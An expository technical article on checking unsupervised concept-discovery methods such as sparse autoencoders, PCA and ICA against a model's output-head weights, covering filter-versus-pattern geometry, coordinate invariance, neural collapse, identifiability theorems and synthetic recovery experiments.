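# Using a model's own readout weights as ground truth for validating concept discovery

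## What is being checked, and against which reference answers

Concept discovery is a branch of interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work inside. Its methods split the numbers a network computes on its way to an answer into parts, in the hope that each part stands for one concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define a concept as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have, such as being about cats. Most concept discovery methods work without labels, so they can find concepts nobody thought to look for. But this leaves researchers without reference answers to check the results against, because nobody has a list of a network's true concepts.

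One remedy is to take part of the reference answers from the network itself. The final layer of most classifiers and language models has one set of weights for each possible output, such as the class "dog" or the word "Paris", and those weights determine which internal direction raises that output's score. If a method finds the same directions without access to the weights, that counts in its favour, though how much depends on what the weights represent and how one measures agreement.

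### Activations and the output head

A network passes its input through a series of layers. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers, the activation. Let h stand for the last activation before the output, with d numbers in it. The output head turns h into scores by a linear formula:

s = Wh + b

The matrix W contains the readout weights, one row per class. In a language model, the classes are tokens (words or pieces of words), and W is called the unembedding. The score for a class is the dot product of its row w with h, plus a constant from b. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

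If the activation moves by a step v, the score for the class changes by w·v, so among all steps of the same length, the one along w raises that score the most. But softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same vector to every row of W leaves every probability unchanged. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, deal with this by subtracting the average score from every score, which is equivalent to subtracting the average row from each row of W. A raw row and a centred row can point in noticeably different directions, so anyone making a comparison with readout weights has to specify which one they use.

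A network can also hold more concepts than its activation has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Only d directions can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. If few concepts are present at once, the interference between them stays small. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that a nonlinear step can then filter out much of this interference.

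Some overlap is unavoidable in a language model's output head. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that language models represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. They cite a geometric bound that among n unit vectors in d dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))) or more. For 50,000 vectors in 2,000 dimensions, the bound is about 0.02, an angle of nearly 89 degrees, so the overlap can be small even with many more vectors than dimensions. In four families of open models, they found that the mean squared overlap between readout rows, after scaling each row to length one, falls roughly as 1/d.

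### Four ways of splitting an activation

Suppose a researcher records activations for many inputs and stacks them as the rows of a matrix A. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, describe most unsupervised methods as versions of one factorisation:

A ≈ ZD

D is the dictionary, and its rows, called atoms, are directions in activation space. Each row of Z lists how much of each atom goes into one activation. The methods differ in the constraints they put on Z and D.

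Principal component analysis (PCA) makes the atoms perpendicular and picks them in order of how much the activations vary along them. No other linear method with the same number of atoms reconstructs the data with less squared error. But PCA can produce at most d atoms, and the concepts in a network in superposition need not be perpendicular.

Independent component analysis (ICA) first centres and whitens the activations, which means rescaling them until every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. It then rotates the axes until the data along each one look as unlike a bell curve as possible. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) explains that a direction that responds strongly to a few kinds of token and hardly at all to the rest will have a lopsided or heavy-tailed distribution, while a random direction will look closer to a bell curve. ICA, too, finds at most d components.

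Non-negative matrix factorisation forbids negative numbers in both Z and D, so atoms cannot cancel one another and tend to represent parts of a whole. The method suits layers whose activations are non-negative.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) drop the limit of d atoms and require instead that each activation use only a few of them. An SAE is a small network with an encoder and a decoder, trained on the activations of the model under study:

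z = σ(E(h − c) + e)

ĥ = Dᵀz + c

Here E holds the encoder weights, c and e are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets weak responses to zero. The entries of z are the latents. Each has a row of E that detects it and an atom in D that writes it back into the reconstruction ĥ. Training in the basic version minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the second term, the sum of the absolute values of the latents, penalises using many latents at once. The TopK version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained on GPT-4 with 16 million latents, has no penalty and simply keeps the K largest latents for each input.

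An SAE latent therefore has two directions, one for detecting and one for writing, which may differ. The same is true of an ICA component, for which Liu and Han distinguish a "reading map" from a "writing map". Anyone comparing a discovered direction with a readout row has to choose which of the two to use.

### What reconstruction error leaves open

Researchers usually grade these methods first by how well they rebuild the activations. The common measure is explained variance:

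1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average every time. This measures how much of the activation survives the split. It gives no direct information about whether the atoms are the model's concepts.

For any invertible matrix M, ZD equals (ZM⁻¹)(MD), so the atoms in MD can look nothing like those in D and still give an identical reconstruction. Only the constraints can favour one set over the other. Sparsity helps narrow the choice but does not settle it. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE that uses one latent per input, which could reconstruct perfectly by scattering atoms densely over the whole space without finding any structure.

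The gap also appears in ordinary training runs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more frequent than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all from the most frequent ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. In an easier version where all directions were equally frequent, TopK recovered almost all of them, but another type explained 67% of the variance while closely matching only 3 of the 3,200. An SAE can therefore explain around 70% of the variance and still find almost none of the right directions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used set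 of tests for SAEs, treat good reconstruction at a given sparsity as "necessary but not sufficient".

### Three sources of known directions

Korznikov and colleagues could count the failures because they had planted the answers. Researchers studying a real model have to get their reference directions from another source, and what "known" means depends on that source.

The model learns its **readout weights** during training and uses them every time it produces an output. They can be copied from the model's files, so nobody has to estimate them. Adding a step v to the last activation changes a score by exactly w·v, where w is the row of weights for that score. But each row belongs to a class or token, so a concept without its own output has no row. The rows also apply directly only to the last activation. The logit lens applies the same matrix to earlier layers, but this assumes that those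 layers already use the final layer's coordinates.

**Fitted probes.** A linear probe is a classifier trained separately from the model to predict a label from its activations. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) gave the probe the same form as an output head, softmax(Wh + b), but fitted a separate one at each layer and prevented it from influencing the model. Probes can supply a direction for any labelled concept at any layer, and the fitting problem is convex, so it has no suboptimal local minima.

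A probe shows that information is present in a form that a linear classifier can use, but not that the model uses it. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, its random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. The direction a probe finds also depends on the examples. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the case of a probe for "is a politician", which cannot distinguish that concept from "is political" if the data contain only people's names, or from "is a person" if the other examples are random tokens. Rocchi and colleagues use a related source, the concept directions of models trained with labelled concepts as an intermediate step. They call these a partial reference, since the labels reflect human choices and may miss much of what the network represents.

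**Planted directions.** A researcher invents the directions and generates activations from them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) draws 16,384 random unit vectors in 768 dimensions and makes each activation by adding up a sparse selection of them, each with its own strength. The reference answers cover every direction and record when each one is active, but the activations don't come from a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, on the grounds that an SAE that fails when its own assumptions hold by design is unlikely to work on a real language model.

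Unlike probes and planted directions, readout weights are part of the model. Removing a readout row removes the model's score for the corresponding class. Deleting a probe leaves the model's outputs unchanged, and planted directions exist only in the program that generated the data.

A readout row and a planted direction can also differ, even for the same concept. The readout row is a filter, a direction along which the head reads the concept out of the activation. The planted direction is a pattern, the direction in which the activation moves when the concept appears.

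### Scoring the agreement

The basic measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on the vectors' directions, and is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The matching score is the average similarity between atoms and references after they are paired one to one to make the total similarity as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently. If one list is longer than the other, the surplus directions stay unpaired and do not affect the average, so a large dictionary is not penalized for atoms that match nothing.

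For example, three reference directions could lie along the axes of a three-dimensional space, with three atoms of length one: (0.8, 0.6, 0), (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 0.28, 0.96). Each atom's coordinates are then its cosines with the three reference directions.

| | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Reference 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Atom 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Atom 3 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

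The best pairing matches atom 1 with reference 2, atom 2 with reference 1, and atom 3 with reference 3. Its cosines are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.96, so the matching score is their average, 0.72. Taking the highest remaining cosine first gives an average of only 0.59, because it pairs atom 3 with reference 3 (0.96) and then atom 1 with reference 1 (0.80), which leaves atom 2 with reference 2 at zero.

Korznikov and colleagues use a more lenient rule that matches each reference to its nearest atom, even if that atom is already matched to another reference. Atom 1 is then matched to both reference 1 and reference 2, and the average rises to 0.79. Averaging can also make the matches look better than they are. Korznikov and colleagues use a threshold of 0.8 for a close match, and only one reference in this example reaches it under either rule.

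The score also depends on whether the sign of the cosine counts. If atom 3 pointed the opposite way, the score would stay at 0.72 under Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's convention, which ignores the sign. Under Xiao and Wilson's, which keeps it, the best available pairing would average 0.47. Keeping the sign makes sense for SAEs because their latents cannot go negative, so an atom and its opposite represent different things. Ignoring it is fairer for PCA and ICA, where the sign of a component is arbitrary.

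Other scores ignore geometry and measure how well a latent predicts a label. In best single-latent prediction, a researcher tries every latent as a detector for a labelled concept and keeps the best result. Gao and colleagues did this for 61 yes-or-no tasks, fitting a one-variable logistic classifier to each latent. They warned that the test relies on strong assumptions about which concepts are natural. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) pairs each labelled concept with the unit that has the highest F1 score, which combines the share of a detector's positive results that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does the same kind of test with maps of the Earth's surface, using a latent's activation to score whether a pixel belongs to a mapped class. A latent can do well on such tests even if its atom points well away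 from the reference direction, for instance because it tracks something that usually accompanies the concept.

Sparse probing allows a few latents instead of one. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it for individual neurons, as a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights. Karvonen and colleagues apply it to SAEs by picking the k latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then fitting a linear probe to those. High accuracy at k = 1 suggests that the SAE has isolated the concept in one latent. A jump in accuracy between k = 1 and k = 2 suggests that two latents share it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in *A is for Absorption* for words beginning with L, where one latent responded to the capital letter and another to the lowercase letter.

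Small differences in these accuracies may mean little. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the standard sparse-probing test five times on one SAE, varying only the random seed. From the spread, he calculated that at k = 1, the accuracies of two SAEs, each tested once, would have to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be trustworthy. A later variant with 113 labelled datasets instead of 5 lowered this threshold to 0.004. It was the most reliable of the quality scores he audited, but it was still poor at distinguishing SAEs of the same basic design.

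## Theory: when a discovered direction should match a readout weight

A concept's pattern and its filter point in the same direction only under special conditions. The cosine between them can therefore be low even when a discovery method finds the pattern exactly and the output head reads the concept without error.

### Why a good filter points away from its concept

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, start from a simple model in which an activation is the sum of two parts:

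h = αs + βd

Here s is the signal, the direction that carries the concept (and no longer the vector of scores), and α is how strongly the concept is present. The vector d is a distractor, the direction of something unrelated that is present with strength β. Both directions have length one. A filter w applied to this activation gives

w·h = α(w·s) + β(w·d)

so it recovers α alone only if w·d = 0 and w·s = 1. The filter has to be perpendicular to the distractor, whatever the direction of the signal. In two dimensions this fixes its direction completely. If θ is the angle between s and d, the cosine between w and s is sin θ.

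If s = (1, 0) and d = (0.9, 0.436), the two directions are about 26 degrees apart, and the filter that meets both conditions is w = (1, −2.06). With α = 2 and β = 3, the activation is (4.7, 1.31), and w·h = 4.7 − 2.7 = 2, which equals α. But the cosine between w and s is only 0.44. If s were a discovered atom and w a readout row, this would be far below the 0.8 that Korznikov and colleagues require for a close match, even though neither direction contains any error.

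In more than two dimensions, many filters can cancel the distractor, and sin θ is the highest cosine any of them can reach with the signal. To reach 0.8, the signal and the distractor must be at least 53 degrees apart. A single random distractor barely lowers this limit in a large network, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, but many distractors together lower it more. If a filter in 768 dimensions has to cancel 384 random directions, half of the signal's squared length typically lies in the span of those directions, and the best possible cosine is about 0.71. In superposition, no filter can be perpendicular to all the other concepts, so the best filter is a compromise that depends on which concepts vary most.

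### Converting a filter into a pattern

Brain researchers met this problem before interpretability researchers did. They often train linear classifiers on recordings from many sensors and use the weights to infer where in the brain a signal comes from. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that the weights can be badly misleading. In one of their examples, two conditions differ only in the first of two channels, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), giving the second channel twice the weight of the first because it helps cancel the shared noise. The signal lies along (1, 0), so its cosine with the weights is only 0.45.

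They also gave a conversion. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each pair of coordinates varies together. For a single filter w, the corresponding pattern is

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

This is the result of using ordinary linear regression to predict each coordinate of h from the filter's output, w·h. The numerator is the covariance between the activation and the filter's output, and the denominator is the variance of that output. In the example with α and β, if the two strengths are uncorrelated, Σw is the variance of α times s and the denominator is the variance of α, so a = s no matter how strong the distractor is.

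If α and β are correlated, the converted direction is no longer the concept's direction alone, because it also has a component along d. It may still correctly describe what usually changes when the concept appears. Haufe and colleagues also warn that the conversion cannot fix a filter that extracts the wrong thing.

The filter w and its pattern have the same direction when w is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that Σw is a multiple of w. For this to hold for every filter, the activations must have equal variance in all directions, as they do after whitening. Haufe and colleagues give the condition as uncorrelated channels, which are rare in real brain recordings. But even when channels are uncorrelated, the two directions can differ if the variances are unequal. For example, with variances of 4 and 1, the filter (1, 1) has a pattern along (4, 1), and the cosine between them is 0.86.

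PCA doesn't require a choice between reading and writing directions because its components are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ, which makes the two directions the same for each component. The two directions of an ICA component also coincide in the whitened coordinates where the algorithm works, but they differ when mapped back to the original activations.

The gap appears in real networks too. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) studies concept activation vectors, directions meant to point from inputs without a concept to inputs with it. Researchers usually take them from a linear classifier's weights, so they are filters. The paper proposes using the pattern instead, which for a yes-or-no concept is the difference between the average activations of inputs with and without the concept.

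To compare the pattern with the filter, they needed concepts whose true effect on the activations they could measure. They added timestamps to some images of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of hands, and generated pictures of birds with interchangeable parts. They then made pairs of images with and without each concept and compared each vector with the true direction for the pair. The pattern had a higher cosine with the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16 and on all three datasets, although the filter was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Rescaling the activations before fitting brought the filter closer to the true direction, but the pattern was still closer.

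This result follows partly from the set-up. The difference between group averages is close to the average difference within pairs, so the test measures nearly the same thing that the pattern estimates. The result still shows that a classifier's weights can detect a concept better than the pattern does while describing less accurately how the activation changes.

### Which half of a sparse autoencoder to compare

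An SAE latent's encoder weights act as a filter, and its decoder atom acts as a pattern. A readout row w is also a filter, so its natural counterpart is a row of the encoder. A decoder atom is better compared with the readout row's corresponding pattern, Σw / (wᵀΣw).

Suppose an SAE solves the example with s and d perfectly, so that its encoder row lies along w and its decoder atom lies along s. Suppose the output head also reads the concept along w. The encoder row then has a cosine of 1 with the readout row, but the decoder atom has a cosine of only 0.44 with it. Converting the readout row into a pattern first raises the decoder atom's cosine to 1. A low score for decoder atoms may therefore come from the choice of comparison.

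The encoder is only approximately a filter in this sense, because the nonlinear step after it can remove some interference that a linear filter would have to cancel. An encoder row may therefore stay closer to the concept's own direction than the readout row, even if both detect the concept equally well.

Doumanoglou and colleagues argue for learning both a filter direction and a pattern direction for each concept because the two have different uses. In an image classifier, the filter locates the parts of an image where the concept is present. Moving the activation along the pattern shows how the model's prediction would change if more of the concept were present.

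### Two changes that leave every output the same

So far we have taken the coordinates of the activation as given. But we can change the readout weights in two ways that alter the cosines without affecting any prediction.

The first is to add the same vector to every readout row, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Suppose a head has two perpendicular rows, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding (5, 5) to both gives (6, 5) and (5, 6), and the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.98. Both rows now point mostly along the shared vector, and so would any atom that seemed to match them.

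The second is a change of hidden coordinates. For any invertible matrix A, replacing each activation h with Ah and the readout matrix W with WA⁻¹ leaves the scores unchanged, because (WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh.

For instance, suppose a head has four rows, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a discovered atom v = (1, 1) matches the first row perfectly. If we triple the first coordinate of every activation and divide the first coordinate of every row by three, the atom becomes (3, 1) and the first row becomes (1/3, 1).

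| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the atom and the first row | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Cosine between the first two rows | 0 | −0.80 |
| Change in the first score when the atom is added | 2 | 2 |

The last line is the dot product w·v, which stays the same under any such change of coordinates. An atom's effect on a score is therefore a property of the function the model computes, while the angle between the atom and the row also depends on the choice of coordinates.

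Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, trace the problem to a difference between two kinds of vector. Displacements, such as decoder atoms and patterns, are multiplied by A, while linear readouts, such as probes, encoder rows and readout rows, are multiplied by its inverse. Computers store both as lists of d numbers, so they are easy to confuse. An encoder row and a readout row that are parallel stay parallel in all coordinates, but a decoder atom and a readout row can be parallel in one set of coordinates and far from parallel in another, as in the example. In general, only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve cosines.

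The coordinates also affect what an SAE finds. Yao and colleagues show that adjusting the encoder and decoder can keep every latent the same after a change of coordinates, but the squared reconstruction error will differ unless the change is a rotation or reflection. In the example, an error in the first coordinate would count nine times as much as before. Retraining an SAE on the new activations could therefore produce different latents, even though the model's outputs are identical.

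One could object that a trained network has one particular set of weights, so its angles are facts about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this but argue that a researcher should show that the angles are stable across training runs before claiming anything more general. The objection is somewhat persuasive for someone who only wants to know whether a method found a certain row in a certain model. But it does not justify comparing a decoder atom with a readout row, because the atom is a pattern and the row is a filter in any coordinates.

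The freedom available in practice depends on the architecture. If the last activation comes straight from a linear layer, that layer can absorb any invertible A. If it comes from a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, the network can in general absorb only positive rescaling and reordering of the coordinates. The example above is such a rescaling, so even a ReLU network allows it. Yao and colleagues also point out that the freedom varies within a model. In a standard attention layer, one can transform the query and key vectors, which determine how much each token attends to the others, without changing the main activation passed between layers.

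### Centring and the causal inner product

Subtracting the average row removes the first kind of freedom. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and so do (6, 5) and (5, 6). Their cosine is −1 in both cases, because centring always turns two rows into opposites. However, centring requires choosing how to weight the tokens in the average. Equal weights give a rare token as much influence as a common one, and weighting by frequency would produce different centred rows.

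In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) use differences between rows instead, so any vector shared by the rows cancels. Their direction for the concept "male to female", for example, is the average of differences such as the row for "queen" minus the row for "king". They prove that if all such differences are parallel, the log-odds of "queen" over "king", given that the next word is one of the two, are a linear function of the activation's component along their common direction.

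A concept also has a direction in activation space, defined from pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Adding this second direction to an activation changes the probability of the concept without affecting unrelated concepts, so it is a pattern. The two directions generally differ in the original coordinates.

To connect them, Park and colleagues look for a different way of measuring angles, one in which concepts that can vary freely of each other are perpendicular. French versus English and male versus female are such a pair, since all four combinations exist. They call this a causal inner product, and prove that it turns the filter of each concept into its pattern. Their version for two row differences u and u′ is

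⟨u, u′⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹u′

where C is the covariance matrix of the readout rows, with every token in the vocabulary counted once. The pattern for a filter u is then C⁻¹u. Haufe and colleagues multiply by the covariance of the activations, and here one multiplies by the inverse covariance of the rows, so the two conversions need not agree.

Changing to the coordinates that this inner product defines also removes the second kind of freedom. The cosine between an atom v and a centred row u becomes

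(u·v) / √((uᵀC⁻¹u)(vᵀCv))

For the head with four rows, C is the identity matrix before the change of coordinates and has 1/9 and 1 on its diagonal afterwards. The formula gives 1.00 in both cases, while the ordinary cosine falls to 0.60 after the change. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two steps, shifting the rows and applying an invertible map, to put activations and readout rows in a shared space.

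To derive the formula for the inner product, Park and colleagues assume that freely varying concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary, and that enough of these concepts exist to span the whole space. These assumptions leave d numbers undetermined. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for doing so. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that the method handles only two-valued concepts that pairs of single tokens can express. The method also requires C⁻¹, which does not exist for an image classifier with fewer classes than dimensions, because the rows of its readout matrix do not vary in every direction.

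Park and colleagues tested the idea on the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with the concept's direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Under the new inner product, most pairs of concept directions were nearly perpendicular, but those for related concepts, such as different verb forms, were less so.

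The near-perpendicularity is weaker evidence than it looks. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same orthogonality almost everywhere, including where it should not occur. According to Yao and colleagues' summary of their argument, high dimensionality alone can produce it, and so can whitening. This undermines the claim that the inner product captures meaning, but the formula can still be used to correct for arbitrary coordinates, since that depends only on algebra.

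### Neural collapse

In one well-studied situation, training itself brings the filter and the pattern together. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of image classifier on seven standard datasets and kept going long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. They observed four changes in the last layer, which they named neural collapse:

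- The activations for images of the same class draw together around their class average.
- The class averages, measured from the overall average, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine between any two approaches −1/(C − 1).
- Each class's readout row lines up with its centred class average.
- The network's decision comes down to choosing the class with the nearest average.

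The centred class average is a pattern, since it describes how the activation differs when the class is present, and the readout row is a filter. The third change matters most for matching because it gives the two the same direction. In a collapsed network, a method that finds the centred class averages will therefore also find the readout rows.

This follows from the conversion formula. If every activation sits at its class average and the averages are equally spaced, the activations have the same variance in every direction that the averages span. For any readout row w in that space, Σw is then a multiple of w, so converting the filter into a pattern does not change its direction. There are also no distractors to filter out, because images of the same class have identical activations.

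Even here, the result depends on the discovery method. A sparse method can use the centred class averages as atoms and describe each activation as the overall average plus one atom. PCA cannot single out these atoms, because it ranks directions by variance, and every direction in the (C − 1)-dimensional space they span has the same variance. Any set of perpendicular axes in that space is an equally valid PCA solution. A low matching score for PCA is therefore expected on a fully collapsed network, even though the readout rows and class averages agree perfectly.

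*Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) relies on the alignment. It uses the rows of the output head as a stand-in for the arrangement of the class averages, which avoids computing the averages from data.

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions under which researchers normally expect neural collapse, and training a language model to predict the next token breaks all four. The number of classes must be at most d + 1, but vocabularies run to tens of thousands of tokens. The classes must have equal numbers of examples, but some tokens are far more common than others. The labels must be free of noise, but the same context can have several correct continuations. Training must continue past zero error, but developers seldom train for more than a few passes over the data.

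Wu and Papyan trained small language models of many widths and depths on simple children's stories with 29,233 distinct tokens. For each token, they averaged the activations from which the model had to predict it and compared this average with the token's readout row. Several aspects of collapse strengthened as the models grew and trained for longer, such as the tightening of activations around their averages. Direct alignment between the averages and the rows did not appear to strengthen, although it varied less from one token to another. Their largest model had 205 million parameters, so much larger models may behave differently, but the results give no reason to expect that scale alone will make a language model's readout rows match its patterns.

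### What identifiability theorems guarantee

Neural collapse concerns what training tends to produce. Identifiability theorems ask how much the outputs alone determine about the activations.

Suppose two language models with d-dimensional activations give the same probability to every token in every context, and neither has a bias term in its output head. The log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is the difference between their rows, multiplied by the activation. Choose one token as a baseline and d others, and stack the d row differences into a square matrix, L for the first model and L′ for the second. Since the probabilities are the same,

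Lh = L′h′

for every context. If L and L′ are both invertible, then h′ = (L′)⁻¹Lh. A single fixed matrix turns all of the first model's activations into the second's. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a result of this kind for a broad family of models that includes classifiers and next-token predictors. The requirement that L be invertible is a diversity condition, which means that the rows must differ from one another in enough independent directions. A classifier with ten classes and 512 dimensions cannot meet it, since it has only nine independent differences.

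The theorem implies that the two models differ by at most a linear map. But it doesn't constrain A, the change of hidden coordinates, so it doesn't guarantee that cosines are preserved. The models must still share properties that survive a linear map, such as whether the differences between several pairs of rows are parallel. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a related theorem from *All or None* (2024) that, under specific conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none of them. All these results assume exactly equal probabilities, which two separately trained models will achieve only approximately.

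Two later theorems connect the activations to the process that generated the data. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) covers ordinary classifiers. It assumes that each input comes from hidden factors through a function that loses no information, and that the factors lie on a sphere, clustered around a central vector for each class. If the class vectors are diverse enough and the classifier reaches the lowest possible loss, its activations are a linear transformation of the true factors, which can include more than the class labels.

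Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) study next-token prediction in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. They assume that discrete hidden concepts generate the text, and they again need a diversity condition. They show that, under these assumptions, the activation is approximately a linear transformation of the log-probabilities of the hidden concepts given the context, so a linear probe should be able to recover those log-probabilities.

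Both theorems support looking for concepts as directions in the last activation. Neither implies that a particular concept lies along a readout row, because the linear transformation is unknown, and a discovery method needs further assumptions about the factors to determine it. ICA can determine it if the factors are statistically independent, there are as many of them as dimensions, and at most one is Gaussian. It then recovers each factor's filter and pattern, up to order, sign and length.

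Even when a method recovers the factors, how well they match the output head depends on how the model uses them. If a class's score depends on only one factor, apart from anything shared by all classes, its readout row is parallel to that factor's filter and stays parallel under any change of coordinates. If the score depends on several factors, the row is a weighted sum of their filters. For example, if two perpendicular filters have equal weight, the row has a cosine of 0.71 with each, and a method that correctly separated the two factors would match the row less well than one that merged them.

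## Synthetic tests where the true directions are known

A change of coordinates can alter what an SAE learns without altering any of the model's outputs. Researchers can't tell which set of latents is closer to the truth in a real model, but they can on artificial data, because they chose the true directions themselves. They can also use artificial data to test scores meant to show how well an SAE has found a model's concepts. Such a score should be higher for SAEs that find more of the true directions.

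### How an output head stretches activations

Xiao and Wilson study SAEs trained close to the output head. These SAEs can be trained on the centred scores instead of the activation, since the scores contain everything that determines the model's output. But an output head amplifies some directions of the activation much more than others, which affects training.

To isolate the amplification, they use a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into three simpler ones. For the centred readout matrix W_c, it gives

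W_c = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in activation space, and the columns of U are perpendicular directions in score space. Σ is a diagonal matrix of positive singular values, which Xiao and Wilson call gains. Multiplying an activation by W_c takes its component along each column of V, multiplies that component by its gain, scales the matching column of U by the result, and adds up the scaled columns. The condition number is the largest gain divided by the smallest, ignoring any that are practically zero. If it is 1, the head amplifies all these directions equally.

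For example, a head with the four rows (50, 0.5), (50, −0.5), (−50, 0.5) and (−50, −0.5) has gains of 100 and 1. An error of 0.1 in the first coordinate of the activation shifts each score by 5, which adds up to a squared error of 100. The same error in the second coordinate shifts each score by 0.05, for a total of 0.01. In general, an error with components e₁, e₂ and so on along the columns of V produces a squared error in the scores of

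σ₁²e₁² + σ₂²e₂² + …

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the gains. Gains of 100 and 1 therefore weight squared errors 10,000 to 1, and training an SAE on the scores mostly reduces errors along the strongly amplified direction.

This can hide the difference between two concepts. Suppose they lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which are perpendicular. Multiplying by the gains moves them to (71, 0.71) and (71, −0.71), about one degree apart. A single atom halfway between them can then reconstruct either concept with an error of 1% of that concept's length. In the original coordinates, that atom lies along (1, 0) and has a cosine of only 0.71 with each concept.

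### Recovery depends on where the concepts are sparse

To measure the effect, Xiao and Wilson drew 16 random directions in eight dimensions and built each activation by adding two of them, with strengths between 0.5 and 1.5. They then applied gains with a chosen condition number and trained SAEs on the result. Before computing the matching score, they converted the learned atoms back to the original coordinates so that the score would not penalise the stretching.

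With equal gains, the matching score averaged 0.913 over 20 runs. It fell to 0.86 at a condition number of 3, 0.74 at 10, 0.63 at 30 and 0.506 at 100. Dividing out the gains before training necessarily restored it to 0.913 at every condition number, because the SAE then received the same inputs as with equal gains.

Lost information cannot explain the fall, because dividing by the gains exactly reverses the stretching. When Xiao and Wilson added noise before the stretching, so that both versions contained the same noise, the gap at condition number 100 was still 0.40.

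The weighting of errors explains only part of it. In a separate set of runs at condition number 100, ordinary training on the stretched data gave a matching score of 0.484. Correcting the weights in the loss, while still giving the encoder stretched inputs, raised the score to 0.628. Also removing the stretching from the inputs raised it to 0.818. Correcting the loss closed less than half of the gap, which suggests that stretched inputs also make the encoder harder to train.

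The directions in these experiments were sparse before the stretching, so removing the gains restored exactly the space in which Xiao and Wilson had planted them. The results therefore don't show that researchers should always remove the gains. In another set of runs, Xiao and Wilson kept the condition number at 100 and moved the planted directions into the space of the scores.

| Where the planted directions are sparse | SAE trained on scores | SAE trained without gains |
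|---|---|---|
| Before the gains | 0.503 | 0.836 |
| After the gains | 0.836 | 0.482 |

The two high scores are equal by construction, because the SAE receives the same inputs in both cases. The evidence is in the two low scores, which show how much worse recovery is when the training coordinates do not fit the planted directions.

We can compute the condition number of a real model's output head, but we can't choose which coordinates to train in from that number alone. The right choice depends on which coordinates make the model's concepts sparse, and nobody knows that. A low match between atoms and readout weights could therefore come from a poor choice of coordinates, even if the model uses the readout directions.

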